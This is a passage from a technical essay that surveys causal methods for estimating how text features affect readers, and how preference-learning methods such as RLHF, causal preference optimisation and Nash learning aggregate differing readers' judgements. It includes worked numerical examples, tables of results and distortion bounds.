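where C_Y and C_D stand for how much the omitted content would improve the outcome model and change the weights.

A detailed representation usually improves fidelity and worsens overlap. The *robustness value*, the size of the estimated effect divided by σν, combines the two. Bias could reverse the sign of the effect if C_Y × C_D reached this value. For an estimated effect of 3 points and σ = 10, it is 0.15 when ν² is 4 but only 0.065 when ν² is 21. The researcher still has to judge how large C_Y and C_D might be. Lin and colleagues do this by removing information they know to be relevant and measuring the loss of explanatory power.

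They tested the estimator on Amazon reviews with simulated helpfulness votes, where they knew the true effects. As they increased the number of other features they gave the model from two to nine, its estimates moved closer to the true effects. Overlap got worse, but fidelity improved by more.

Their second test used Reddit posts by people taking one of two weight-loss drugs and compared the estimates with a clinical trial's result. Most representations gave an effect in the right direction, but every confidence interval included both the trial's result and zero. Robustness values were highest for a compact representation built from word categories and for seven facts that a language model had extracted from each post. This is only indirect evidence about readers, because the treatment was a drug the writer had taken, not a text someone had read. The method also gives only average effects.

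### Representations that reveal the treatment

Researchers often summarise a text as an *embedding*, a list of numbers produced by a language model. A good embedding of a review shows whether the review is positive. If positivity is the treatment, researchers then have no pairs of positive and negative reviews with similar embeddings to compare.

*The Confounder Trap* (Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky, 2026) derives an upper limit on how much overlap can remain. Let R be the lowest error rate any classifier can achieve in predicting the treatment from the representation. If a text's assignment probability lies between 0.1 and 0.9, even the best classifier has at least a 10% chance of getting that text wrong. The share of such texts is therefore at most R/0.1. If a classifier is wrong only 1% of the time, no more than 10% of texts can have probabilities in that range.

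Their remedy is to mask the words that define the treatment before training the representation. After masking, "I loved this book" and "I hated this film" differ only in the product, which the analysis may need to adjust for. In a simulation with topic models, which summarise texts by the topics of their words, masking cut the share of documents with treatment probabilities below 0.1 or above 0.9 from 99.98% to 1.7%. It also reduced the squared error of the weighted estimate by about 80%.

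Neubrander and colleagues also tried a more aggressive remedy, LEACE, which removes every linear trace of the treatment from a representation. This restored overlap, but the estimates were as biased as those from a plain comparison of means. A confounder has to predict the treatment, so erasing everything that predicts the treatment also erases the confounders.

They then fine-tuned a small language model on real Amazon reviews with simulated outcomes. For a yes-or-no outcome, masking reduced the bias from 0.15 to 0.03 when confounding was weak and from 0.23 to 0.10 when it was strong. The test was favourable to masking because they had extracted the simulated confounders from the masked text, so masking could not have removed any of them. The method also depends on a list of words that define the treatment, which is easy to write for praise but much harder for condescension. It also estimates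 only average effects.

### Steering a feature while the model writes

Researchers can also generate texts that differ in one feature. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues, 2026) uses sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a language model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of these features have recognisable meanings. The researchers increase one feature's activity by a chosen amount while the model writes, producing versions of the same response in which that feature is weaker or stronger.

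Some features hardly respond to steering, and others do nothing until they suddenly spike. Feldman and colleagues score each feature by how steadily its measured intensity rises with the amount of steering and by whether the text stays coherent. Features from the middle layers scored best in all three models they tried.

Steering also changes other things about a text, so the analysis still has to adjust for them, but full embeddings again reveal the treatment. Feldman and colleagues therefore subtract from each number in the embedding the part that the treatment predicts. They prove that the remaining bias is at most 2Lδ. Here δ is how much the other features still differ between treated and untreated texts after adjustment, and L is how fast the outcome can change with those features. The factor of 2 arises because the effect is the difference between two arms' averages, each of which can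 be wrong by at most Lδ.

Feldman and colleagues generated 607,500 texts and found that the subtraction reduced bias substantially across models and datasets. This seems to contradict the LEACE result, since both methods remove what the treatment predicts, but the designs differ. Feldman and colleagues compared steered versions of the same starting texts, so topic was already balanced between the arms. They also simulated outcomes from the embeddings that remained after the subtraction, so the simulation couldn't show any bias caused by discarding a confounder. I don't expect the method to do as well on reviews collected from the web.

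Feldman and colleagues report conditional effects, but these show whether a feature works better in texts with certain content, not whether it works better for certain readers.

### The generating model's own representation

Imai and Nakamura take their representation of the text from an open-source model, Llama 3, instead of learning one from the experiment's limited data. They ask the model to write biographies with or without a military background and show each respondent one at random. Because the model is open, they can record the internal numbers from which it produced each text. For existing biographies, they ask the model to repeat the text word for word and record the numbers as it does so.

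Generating the texts doesn't remove confounding by itself. A model asked for a veteran's biography may also change the candidate's education or family, because those details are correlated with military service in its training data. Imai and Nakamura therefore train a network to find a *deconfounder*, a smaller summary of the model's internal numbers that captures everything relevant to the outcome except military background. They estimate the assignment probability from this summary because the full set of internal numbers would determine the treatment.

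The crucial assumption is *separability*, which means that the feature can change without the others changing. A military background probably meets this condition, since a biography can mention service and keep the same education and family. "Being persuasive" probably doesn't, because a text's other features make it persuasive. In simulations, Imai and Nakamura's estimates had less bias and smaller errors than those of methods that learn from standard embeddings. In the biography experiment, military experience significantly affected voters' ratings on average, but the main method doesn't estimate how the effect varies between voters.

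### Features that readers perceive differently

So far the feature has been a property of the text, but readers can perceive the same text differently. One reader may notice a passing reference to the navy that another misses, and a joke can strike one reader as friendly and another as sarcastic. What a reader perceives may also depend on personal characteristics that affect the rating. Veterans, for example, might be more likely to notice the reference and to favour the candidate, so comparing readers who noticed it with readers who didn't would be misleading.

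Imai and Nakamura's extension treats the actual feature as an *instrument*, meaning that it affects the outcome only by changing perception. Suppose that mentioning military service raises the share of readers who perceive a military background from 10% to 70%, and raises the average rating by 3 points. The whole increase must come from the 60% of readers whose perception changed, so the average effect on those readers is 3/0.6 = 5 points. This calculation assumes that mentioning service never makes anyone less likely to perceive a military background, and that it doesn't affect ratings in some other way, for example by making the biography longer.

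The estimate is an average over readers whose perception of the text changes with its wording. We can't identify these readers individually, because we observe how each reader perceives only one version. A developer therefore couldn't use the estimate to decide which version to give each reader.

### Moving results to a different set of texts

Researchers often want to apply a trial's results to texts that differ from those in the trial. Lin and colleagues' Text-Transport method gives each text in the trial a weight equal to its probability among the new texts divided by its probability in the trial. Suppose harsh comments make up 20% of a trial and 60% of a forum. Harsh comments then get a weight of 3 and the others get 0.5. If readers rate harsh comments 2 and the others 7 on average, the trial's mean is 6 and the estimate for the forum is 4.

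Real texts don't come in two kinds, so the weights have to be estimated with a model. One method trains a classifier to tell the two collections apart and converts its probabilities into weights. The other prompts GPT-3 to imitate each collection and calculates the weights from the probabilities it gives each text. Lin and colleagues compared both methods with a baseline that trains a model on the trial and uses it to predict responses in the new collection. The table shows the error in the estimated average response, relative to the spread of responses.

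| Dataset | Prediction baseline | Classifier weights | GPT-3 weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews (simulated response) | 0.073 | 0.019 | 0.035 |
| Emotional tone of sentences | 0.903 | 0.832 | 0.378 |
| Hate speech, Reddit to Gab | 0.351 | 0.257 | 0.943 |

The classifier beat the baseline each time, though only slightly on emotional tone. The GPT-3 weights were unreliable because the probability of any exact text is tiny, and a ratio of two tiny numbers can be very large.

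Effects differed between the two social networks. Internet slang had no significant effect on whether people judged a Reddit comment hateful. When the Reddit results were reweighted to match Gab, slang made comments seem less hateful, and estimates made directly from Gab data also showed a decrease. Weighting cannot help with texts that could never have appeared in the trial. Lin and colleagues give the example of moving from technical manuals to Shakespeare's poetry.

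Text-Transport estimates average natural effects. It changes the mix of texts but not the mix of readers, so its estimate from a trial on experts is still an average over experts.

### Searching for the feature worth changing

All of these methods start with a feature the researcher has chosen. Wibisono and Wang instead search for the *maximally influential feature*, the one with the largest effect on the outcome. They represent a candidate feature as a function f that gives each text a score between ε and 1 − ε, where ε is a small positive number. For formality, the score might be the share of raters who would call the text formal. The feature's effect is the difference in average outcome between drawing texts with probabilities weighted by f (the feature is "on") and drawing them with probabilities weighted by 1 − f (the feature is "off").

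This definition ensures overlap because it gives every text some weight on both sides. A separate setting controls how common the feature must be, so the search can target a rare feature with a large effect or a common one with a smaller effect. Wibisono and Wang also restrict the search to features that someone could change. For example, an instructor can make the description of a statistics course less formal but can't change the course's subject. After the search, their method rewrites a text to increase its score while trying to keep the content the same.

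The search maximises an average effect. If one feature had the effects of text A and another had those of text B, the search would choose the first, whose average effect is 6 points, even though it lowers the outcome by 10 points for readers in group S. In the course example, the outcome is total enrolment, so the method has no data on individual readers.

### Effects of features by reader

To estimate conditional effects by reader, a model must let the effect of each feature depend on who is reading. Kaddour and colleagues extended the R-learner in this direction in 2021. Let h(t) be the list of features of text t, and let g(x) be a list of how much each feature matters to readers with covariates x. If the average outcome is g(x) · h(t), the sum of each feature times its importance, then subtracting the reader's expected outcome m(x) gives

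Y − m(x) = g(x) · (h(T) − E[h(T) | x]) + noise

where T is the text the reader received. This has the same form as the R-learner's equation for two texts, with a list of features in place of a single yes-or-no assignment. The effect of switching a reader from text t′ to text t is g(x) · (h(t) − h(t′)), which the researcher can calculate even for texts that nobody has read.

For example, suppose a unit of warmth is worth 1 point to experts and 3 to novices, while a unit of technical detail is worth 4 to experts and −5 to novices. A revision that adds one unit of each helps experts by 5 points and harms novices by 2. Estimating these differences requires a lot of data. Ten text features and twenty reader covariates already give 200 possible interactions, each harder to detect than an average effect. Kaddour and colleagues tested their method on graph-structured treatments, such as molecules,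 so it is unclear how well it works for text.

### Readers who write their own prompts

The equation above recovers causal effects only if the covariates remove all confounding. This is doubtful for chatbot users because they choose what to ask. In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's example, medical experts ask niche questions and so receive answers containing the jargon they prefer.

In a hypothetical example, experts choose a jargon-filled answer over a plain one 80% of the time and lay users do so 30% of the time, whatever the topic. Experts write 90% of the prompts about rare diseases and 10% of the prompts about common ones. The jargon-filled answer then wins 75% of comparisons about rare diseases and 35% of those about common ones. A reward model trained on these comparisons without information about who is asking will score jargon-filled answers higher for rare diseases. A lay user who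 has just been diagnosed with a rare disease will then get a jargon-filled answer, which lay users reject 70% of the time.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar propose estimating preferences separately for each type of user, which requires the causal assumptions to hold within each type. Among lay users, for example, there must be no other characteristic that influences both the texts they see and their choices. Lay users must also have some chance of seeing every combination of prompt and answer features. If no lay user asks about rare diseases, researchers can't learn from the data which answers lay users would want to those questions.

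Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured how much the second condition matters by simulating labellers whose aim was either helpfulness or harmlessness. They took prompts from HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which some prompts ask for help and others try to provoke harmful answers. They varied the share of prompts that matched the labeller's aim and, for each share, trained three reward models on 30,000 comparisons.

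The base model takes the labeller's aim as one more input. The two-headed model learns one shared summary of the text and scores it separately for each aim. The adversarial model, the proposed remedy, adds another network that tries to predict the labeller's aim from the summary, and training penalises summaries that let it succeed. This discourages the model from using the type of prompt as a substitute for the labeller's aim. The table gives accuracy on prompts that didn't match the labeller's aim.

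| Matching prompts in training | Base | Two-headed | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 70% | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% |
| 60% | 59.6% | 62.4% | 63.0% |
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |

With no mismatched prompts in training, the adversarial model is slightly less accurate than the base model. With 10% mismatched prompts, its accuracy rises by 5.4 points, more than it gains when the share goes from 10% to 50%. The base model gains only 1 point from the same 10%. A developer who assigned even a small share of prompts at random might therefore get much of the benefit, but only with a model designed to use them. The accuracies are still low, and the labels are synthetic.

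This method does give effects conditional on a user's aim, but only if the dataset records that aim. Real users rarely state their aims. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest inferring these aims from demographics or past conversations, or asking users to explain their choices. But if users write their explanations after seeing the answers, this could cause treatment leakage.

### Readers who leave no rating

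Most people who use a chatbot never rate its answers, and those who do may be unusual. This *selective feedback* can distort results even if the developer assigns texts at random.

If 2% of readers in group M rate texts A and B, compared with 10% of readers in group S, then group S makes up 56% of raters but only 20% of readers. Among raters, the average effect of text A is 0.44 × 10 − 0.56 × 10, or about −1 point, while that of text B is still 5. A developer who relied on the ratings would think that A was harmful on average, although its average effect across all readers is +6, which is higher than B's.

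The standard correction weights each rating by 1 divided by the chance that such a reader would leave a rating. Ratings from M count 50 times and ratings from S count 10 times, which restores the 80/20 split and the average of 6. A doubly robust version also predicts the missing ratings. In this example, the effects within each group were correct even without the correction, because only group membership influenced who left a rating.

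A reader's opinion of an answer often also affects whether they rate it. Suppose 600 of 1,000 similar readers like an answer and 400 dislike it, but only 5% of those who like it leave a rating, compared with 20% of those who dislike it. The developer receives 30 positive ratings and 80 negative ones, so approval looks like 27% instead of 60%. Weighting by group can't fix this, because the error is within a single group. Weighting each positive rating by 20 and each negative one by 5 would recover the 60%, but the developer can't calculate those weights without knowing how many of the silent readers were satisfied. One way to find out is to ask a random sample of readers for a rating and follow up until nearly all of them reply.

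## The case for optimising the average effect

A developer who has outcomes from a fair sample of readers can average them and train the model to raise that average. For texts A and B, this means giving everyone A, even though it lowers the outcome of each reader in group S by 10 points, because A averages 6 points and B averages 5.

The case for this choice starts by counting every reader equally. Among 100 readers, A adds 600 points and B adds 500. Anyone who chooses B must believe that a point is worth at least a third more to a reader in S than to a reader in M. That might be true if readers in S were seriously ill, but it needs an argument. Someone who didn't know which group they were in would also expect to gain more from A, since an 80% chance of gaining 10 points and a 20% chance of losing 10 average out at 6, compared with 5 for B. They might still choose B if they disliked the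 risk.

Losses can also even out over many texts. Suppose someone asks a hundred questions and falls in the minority on a random 20 of them. If each question is like the choice between A and B, a model that always maximises the average gives this reader 600 points, and a model that always chooses the safer text gives 500. The argument fails if the same people are in the minority every time.

The average is also the easiest quantity to estimate, because detecting an equally large difference between groups takes at least four times as many readers. Even so, detecting A's small lead over B would take a very large trial. Because there is only one average, nobody can search through subgroups until one shows a striking result. The developer needs no personal data, can't put a reader in the wrong group, and has only one model to test. Two people who ask the same question get answers from the same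 distribution, so an outside tester sees the same range of answers as other users.

### Causal preference optimisation

Lin and colleagues turned this view into a training method in 2024. Write f(t) for the probability that language model f produces text t, and μ(t) for the average outcome if everyone in the population read t. The model's value is

V(f) = Σ f(t) μ(t)

where the sum runs over all texts. Training should find the model with the highest value.

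μ(t) is an average over readers, so the differences between them are lost before training starts. Relative to the control text, μ(A) is 6 and μ(B) is 5. A policy that writes A with probability q and B otherwise has a value of 5 + q, so training pushes q towards 1. Training would do the same if A gave both groups 6 points, or if it gave M 20 points and took 50 from S.

To estimate V(f), suppose a trial assigned text t with probability R(t). Multiplying and dividing each term of the sum by R(t) turns it into an average over the trial's texts, which the developer can estimate as

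V̂(f) = (1/n) Σ [f(Tᵢ)/R(Tᵢ)] Yᵢ

where Tᵢ is the text that reader i received and Yᵢ is that reader's outcome. If the trial gave A to half the readers and B to the rest, and the policy writes A 80% of the time, outcomes after A get a weight of 1.6 and outcomes after B get 0.4. The estimate averages 0.5 × 1.6 × 6 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 5 = 5.8, which equals 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 5. *Causal preference optimisation* (CPO) adjusts f to make this estimate as large as possible.

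The estimate is unbiased if the trial assigns texts at random with known probabilities, its readers are a random sample of the population, and one reader's outcome doesn't depend on what others read. The model must also never write a text that the trial could not have assigned. Lin and colleagues expect this last condition to cause little trouble in practice, because developers often fine-tune a model on similar texts first. Strictly, though, a trial that draws from a fixed list doesn't meet it, because a language model can write almost anything, including texts that aren't on the list. In their experiments, they estimated R with a language model fine-tuned on the trial's texts, because this worked better than using the known probabilities. An estimated R also gives unlisted texts some probability, but the proof for plain CPO assumes that R is known.

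The weights can vary enormously between texts, which makes the estimate noisy. The doubly robust version, DR-CPO, adds a model μ̂(t) that predicts the average outcome of any text:

V̂(f) = (1/n) Σ [f(Tᵢ)/R(Tᵢ)] (Yᵢ − μ̂(Tᵢ)) + (1/m) Σ [f(T̃ⱼ)/f₀(T̃ⱼ)] μ̂(T̃ⱼ)

The second sum uses m new texts, T̃ⱼ, drawn from a fixed language model f₀, because drawing them from f would require generating a new set after every training step. The first sum uses real outcomes to correct the predictions, as in the doubly robust score.

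Suppose the outcome model ranks the two texts in the wrong order, predicting 4 for A and 7 for B. For the policy that writes A 80% of the time, the second sum averages 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 7 = 4.6. The first sum averages 0.8 × (6 − 4) + 0.2 × (5 − 7) = 1.2, so the two add up to the correct value of 5.8. The estimate is unbiased if either R or μ̂ is right, provided the developer fits them on separate data. In a randomised trial R is known, so the developer can train μ̂ on large collections of confounded text without biasing the result. The variance falls if μ̂ predicts outcomes reasonably well and m is much larger than n.

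Without the first sum, only the outcome model remains. Lin and colleagues show that this is mathematically equivalent to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) with μ̂ as the reward model. In the example above, it would train the policy to write B.

### The 2024 experiments

Lin and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2 7B, a small open model, and updated only a tiny fraction of its parameters. One dataset contained Reddit and Gab comments that crowdworkers had labelled as hateful or not, and the goal was to generate less hateful text. The other came from a randomised experiment on the Hong Kong protests of 2019–2020. Each text in the experiment combined short passages about two or three of seven themes, such as bravery or mistreatment. Respondents read a text and then rated from 0 to 100 how far the United States should support Hong Kong.

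The baselines were a model only fine-tuned on the same texts and a model trained with the outcome model alone. The table gives each method's estimated value. The two columns use different scales, and higher is better in both.

| Method | Hate speech | Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 0.219 | 24.505 |
| Outcome model only | 0.244 | 22.256 |
| CPO | 0.230 | 25.969 |
| DR-CPO | 0.245 | 25.162 |

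GPT-4 also chose between pairs of texts from competing methods on 2,000 prompts per dataset. On the hate speech data, DR-CPO beat both baselines significantly, but its lead over plain CPO was not quite significant. On the Hong Kong data, plain CPO beat both baselines significantly and did better than DR-CPO. Opinions about Hong Kong were hard to predict from such similar texts, and Lin and colleagues suggest that the outcome model added more noise than it removed. Using the outcome model alone gave a lower estimated value than not optimising.

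To simulate an extreme case of confounding, they then multiplied every Hong Kong rating by −1 and trained the outcome models on the reversed ratings. The method that relied only on the outcome model got significantly worse. DR-CPO, which still had the correct ratings in its first sum, did slightly better than before, and Lin and colleagues don't know why.

To check GPT-4's judgements, Lin and colleagues showed 200 of the Hong Kong pairs to 30 people, with about three judging each pair. Agreement between people had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.170, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If both options were equally popular, two people would agree about 58% of the time. Agreement between people and GPT-4 was 0.219. Lin and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 is a reasonable substitute for human judges, but this is weak evidence because the people barely agreed with each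 other.

Low agreement could mean that the judges were guessing, or that they had real and opposing reactions to the same texts. The agreement statistic and the win rate are the same in both cases. The training data contain no information about the readers, so the experiments can't show whether the improvement reached everyone. The outcome in the Hong Kong data is a change of opinion, not a benefit to the reader, so counting readers equally there means giving equal weight to each person's change of opinion.

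### Hidden context and the Borda count

Developers more often train on comparisons than on outcomes like these. Suppose text A lowers the outcome for each reader in S by 30 points instead of 10. A's average effect falls to 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 points, below B's 5. But readers in M, who make up 80% of all readers, still choose A, so training on these comparisons would select the text with the lower average.

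Supporters of the average can answer that the problem is the data. If a trial recorded outcomes, the averages would be 2 and 5, and CPO would choose B. This works for quiz scores but less well for ratings, because one person's 7 out of 10 may be another's 9, and an average gives more influence to people who use the whole scale.

*Understanding Hidden Context in Preference Learning*, by Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, defines *hidden context* as anything that affects people's feedback but is missing from the data given to the reward model. Examples are membership of M or S, and whether an annotator judged helpfulness or harmlessness. The paper proves that ordinary preference learning combines judgements from different contexts by a voting rule called the *Borda count*.

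A text's Borda score is the chance that a random reader prefers it to a random text from the comparison pool. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof that a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks texts by Borda score. When the model fits the data as well as it can, each text's predicted win rate, averaged over opponents, equals its observed win rate. The predicted win rate rises with the text's reward, so a text that wins more often must have a higher reward. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a separate reward for every text. Real reward models share parameters between texts, and Halpern and colleagues describe cases in which a linear model ranks a text too low even though every reader prefers it.

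With only two texts, the Borda winner is whichever one most readers prefer, but with three it also depends on how common each text is in the comparison pool. Suppose the pool also includes the control text C, which scores 0 for everyone. Readers in M prefer A to B and B to C, while readers in S prefer B to C and C to A. A therefore beats B and C in 80% of comparisons each, and B always beats C. If the three texts are equally common and a text ties with itself, A's Borda score is (0.5 + 0.8 + 0.8)/3 = 0.70 and B's is (0.2 + 0.5 + 1)/3 = 0.57. If C makes up 80% of the pool and A and B 10% each, A scores 0.77 and B scores 0.87. With readers' preferences unchanged, B overtakes A once C's share of the pool passes 60%.

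In this example, a large share for C favours the text with the better average. The Borda count tends to give high scores to texts that nearly everyone finds acceptable, and B is nobody's last choice. But the size of C's share may be accidental. Language models often produce many paraphrases of the same answer, and Halpern and colleagues warn that near-duplicates can change the rewards of other texts. They describe a correction that gives less weight to texts that have many similar texts around them, which requires the developer to decide what counts as similar.

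Some developers replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting the reward model. Readers in S then have no influence, and A wins whatever the pool contains.

*Preference Learning in Alignment*, a talk on this research, points out that the Borda count also gives annotators a reason to lie. When C makes up 80% of the pool, readers in M could put A back in first place by claiming to prefer C to B.

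### How much comparisons can cost

So far every reader in these comparisons has chosen the text that does more for them. Real choices are less consistent, and the inconsistency contains some information about how much people care. Let each reader's *utility* for a text, meaning how much they value it, lie between 0 and 1. Each reader's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, so they pick A over B with probability

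σ(b × (utility of A − utility of B))

where b measures how reliably people choose the text they value more.

If we rescale the changed example so that −30 points becomes 0 and +10 becomes 1, text A is worth 1 to readers in M and 0 to readers in S, and text B is worth 0.875 to everyone. Readers in M prefer A only slightly, so when b is 1 they choose it 53% of the time. Readers in S choose it 29% of the time. Overall, A wins 48% of comparisons and loses to B, as it should. But A wins 52% when b is 5 and 74% when b is 20. At a higher b, people choose more reliably, so their choices show less about how strong their preferences are.

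Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage by *distortion*, the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the policy learned from comparisons, in the worst case. A distortion of 2 means that the learned policy may deliver only half of what was possible. They prove that if each reader makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

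(b/2) × (eᵇ + 1)/(eᵇ − 1)

even with unlimited readers. This is about 1.08 when b is 1 and 2.53 when b is 5.

The bound comes from the shape of the sigmoid. A very weak preference shifts the chance of choosing a text by about b/4 per unit of utility, which is 1.25 when b is 5. A full-strength preference, between utilities of 1 and 0, shifts it by only 0.49. Comparisons therefore overweight weak preferences relative to strong ones by a factor of up to 1.25/0.49, or about 2.5.

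To prove that this loss is sometimes unavoidable, Gölz and colleagues construct a population in which the two distortions cancel out. In one example, b = 5 and Z is one text in a large collection. About 20% of readers value Z at 1 and everything else at 0. The other 80% value Z at 0 and everything else at 0.1. With the right proportions, every text, including Z, wins exactly half its comparisons against each of the others. A method therefore has no data that would single out Z and can find it only by luck, even though Z's average utility is about 0.20 and that of each other text is about 0.08. The ratio of these averages is about 2.5, and it approaches 2.53 as the value the majority places on the other texts falls from 0.1 towards zero.

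This is a worst case, and the loss is much smaller in many populations. In the rescaled example, choosing A instead of B loses less than 9% of the achievable utility. The ratio also depends on which point counts as zero. If utility is measured in points above the control text, the same mistake produces an average of 2 across all readers instead of 5, a ratio of 2.5.

Asking each reader for a second comparison can help. If a reader compares Z with two other texts and chooses independently each time, Z wins both comparisons about 31% of the time, because the minority nearly always picks it. Any other text wins both comparisons against ordinary texts only 25% of the time. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain assumptions about how preferences vary, two comparisons per person are enough to recover the whole distribution of preferences. A developer could then maximise the average or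 any other measure of welfare.

A method can exploit this information only if it will sometimes choose an unpopular text. Gölz and colleagues show that the same bound holds for every method, including RLHF, that gives little probability to a text that loses to all the others head to head, however many comparisons each reader makes. When b is 5 in the rescaled example, B is the better text on average but loses most comparisons. A developer has to decide whether to aim for the highest average or for the text that wins most comparisons.

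### Whether ordinary training comes close

*Nash learning from human feedback* doesn't use a reward model. It treats the choice of policy as a game in which two players compete to write the text readers prefer, and looks for a policy that no rival beats on average. Gölz and colleagues prove that this method achieves the lowest possible distortion. Since the policy wins at least half its comparisons against every rival, it also wins at least half against the policy with the highest average utility, and the sigmoid's shape then limits how far its average utility can fall below that policy's. The guarantee holds even when training has to keep the policy close to a reference model. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends it to separate groups of readers.

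RLHF does worse. If the policy can move freely away from the reference model, RLHF's worst-case distortion is at most the square of the lowest possible value.

| b | Chance of picking a text worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest possible distortion | Upper limit for RLHF with no restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

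Gölz and colleagues also show that for large b the worst case for RLHF is at least about b, twice the lowest possible value. They point out that Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard of language models, fits the same Bradley-Terry model to its users' votes. The language model ranked first could therefore be much less useful on average than one ranked lower.

If the policy can move only a limited distance from the reference model, the distortion can grow exponentially with b. This happens when developers collect comparisons on a different mix of texts from the one the reference model writes. Suppose b is 5 and there are three texts, P, Q and R. For 97% of readers, P is worth 0.2, Q is worth 0 and R is worth 1. For the other 3%, Q is worth 1 and P and R are worth 0. If R makes up 99% of the texts being compared, P and Q are almost always compared with R, and they nearly always lose. P beats R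 3.2% of the time, and Q, helped by the minority, beats it 3.6% of the time. The reward model therefore ranks Q above P, although P's average utility is 0.194 and Q's is 0.03.

This would be harmless if the trained policy could write R, which has the highest reward and the highest average utility. But if the reference model almost never writes R and the policy has to stay close to that model, the choice is between P and Q. Training then favours Q, which is about 6.5 times worse than P. In a similar example with b = 10 and a much smaller minority, the favoured response is more than 600 times worse.

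Oko, Ulichney and colleagues reply in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026) that the mismatch causes the exponential growth. Haghtalab co-wrote both the original result and the reply. They study RLHF with *reward clipping*, which caps how high or low a learned reward can go, and still assume that readers choose according to the Bradley-Terry model. Let B be an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between a text's probability in the comparison pool and its probability under the reference model. For a representative range of penalty strengths, the distortion grows in proportion to b × B, ignoring logarithmic factors. In the example with P, Q and R, if the reference model writes R once in 10,000 texts, the ratio for R is 9,900 and B is at least 9.2.

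If the pool and the reference model match, the distortion is at most a constant times b, and no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The reply's subtitle, *RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner*, describes this result fairly, provided "decent" is judged relative to what comparisons allow. When b is 5, the bound of 2.53 still applies to RLHF. A developer can make the pool and the reference model match by having the reference model write the answers that people compare. They usually won't match if the developer reuses a public dataset of comparisons between other models' answers. According to *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, the loss from a mismatch is moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

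A policy can come close to the highest average welfare without reaching it. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) examines how average welfare changes if training gives slightly more weight to one person's judgement on one question. At the policy with the highest average welfare, no such change would affect that average. At the policy RLHF finds, some changes would raise average welfare and others would lower it, with the effects averaging to zero across the training data. A developer could therefore improve average welfare by giving some judgements more weight and others less, but would need to know how much each reader gains or loses to choose the weights.

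## The case for tailoring each text to its reader

A developer who knows something about each reader can give text A to group M and text B to group S. The average gain is then 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9 points, 3 more than if everyone got A. Readers in M still get A, and readers in S gain 5 points instead of losing 10. Readers sometimes volunteer the necessary information, as when a pharmacist mentions her job in a question about a drug interaction.

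### The tailoring gain

Let μ(t, x) be the mean outcome of text t among readers with covariates x. The best policy that ignores covariates gives everyone the text with the highest average outcome. The best policy that uses them gives each kind of reader the text that works best for that kind. The difference between the two policies' values is the *tailoring gain*:

tailoring gain = E[max over t of μ(t, x)] − max over t of E[μ(t, x)]

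where E averages over kinds of reader. For A and B it is 9 − 6 = 3.

Giving each kind of reader the text that works best for them produces an average result at least as good as giving everyone the same text. But tailoring can bring no gain even when a text's effect varies between readers. If text A added 10 points in group M and 6 in group S, while text B added 5 in both, everyone should still get A. Tailoring helps only when different texts work best for different kinds of reader, and only trials of tailored text can show how often that happens.

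The same inequality holds for preferences. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a game in which a player picks one of two answers and then meets a random user, who likes it or doesn't. A player who can meet the user before picking will do at least as well as one who can't. In the paper's example, 51% of users prefer one answer and 49% prefer the other. A model that can't tell users apart can give everyone the majority's choice, which disappoints 49% of them every time, or mix the answers, which disappoints everyone about half the time.

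The gain shrinks if the developer puts readers in the wrong groups. If this happens to 20% of readers in each group, readers in M average 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9 points, and readers in S average 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × (−10) = 2. The overall average is 7.6, so the gain falls from 3 to 1.6. The gain disappears when the error rate reaches 43%. Errors matter more for the smaller group. Because M is four times as large as S, a 20% error rate means that half the readers placed in S belong to M.

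### The value of a policy that uses covariates

Lin and colleagues' formula for a policy's value has no covariates in it. The following short derivation, which goes beyond their paper, adds them. Write f(t | x) for the probability that the policy produces text t for a reader with covariates x. Its value is

V(f) = E[Σ f(t | x) μ(t, x)]

where the sum runs over texts. Suppose a trial assigned text t with probability R(t), whoever the reader was. As in causal preference optimisation, weight each outcome by the policy's probability divided by the trial's, here f(t | x)/R(t), but average only over readers with covariates x. A fraction R(t) of them received text t, so R(t) cancels, and random assignment makes their mean outcome μ(t, x). This leaves Σ f(t | x) μ(t, x), the policy's value for that kind of reader. A randomised trial therefore identifies the value of a tailored policy in each group,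 as long as the researcher recorded the covariates and the policy sticks to texts the trial could have assigned. Without the covariates, the same trial gives only overall averages.

If the trial gave A to half the readers and B to the rest, evaluating the policy that gives A to M and B to S means weighting readers by 2 if they happened to receive the text the policy would have chosen, and by 0 otherwise. The weighted outcomes average 10 in M and 5 in S, which gives 9 overall. The estimate is noisier than a plain average because half the readers have a weight of 0.

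The calculation works for any outcome, so a developer who records sales instead of quiz scores can use it to find the readers who are easiest to exploit.

### Which prompt for which user

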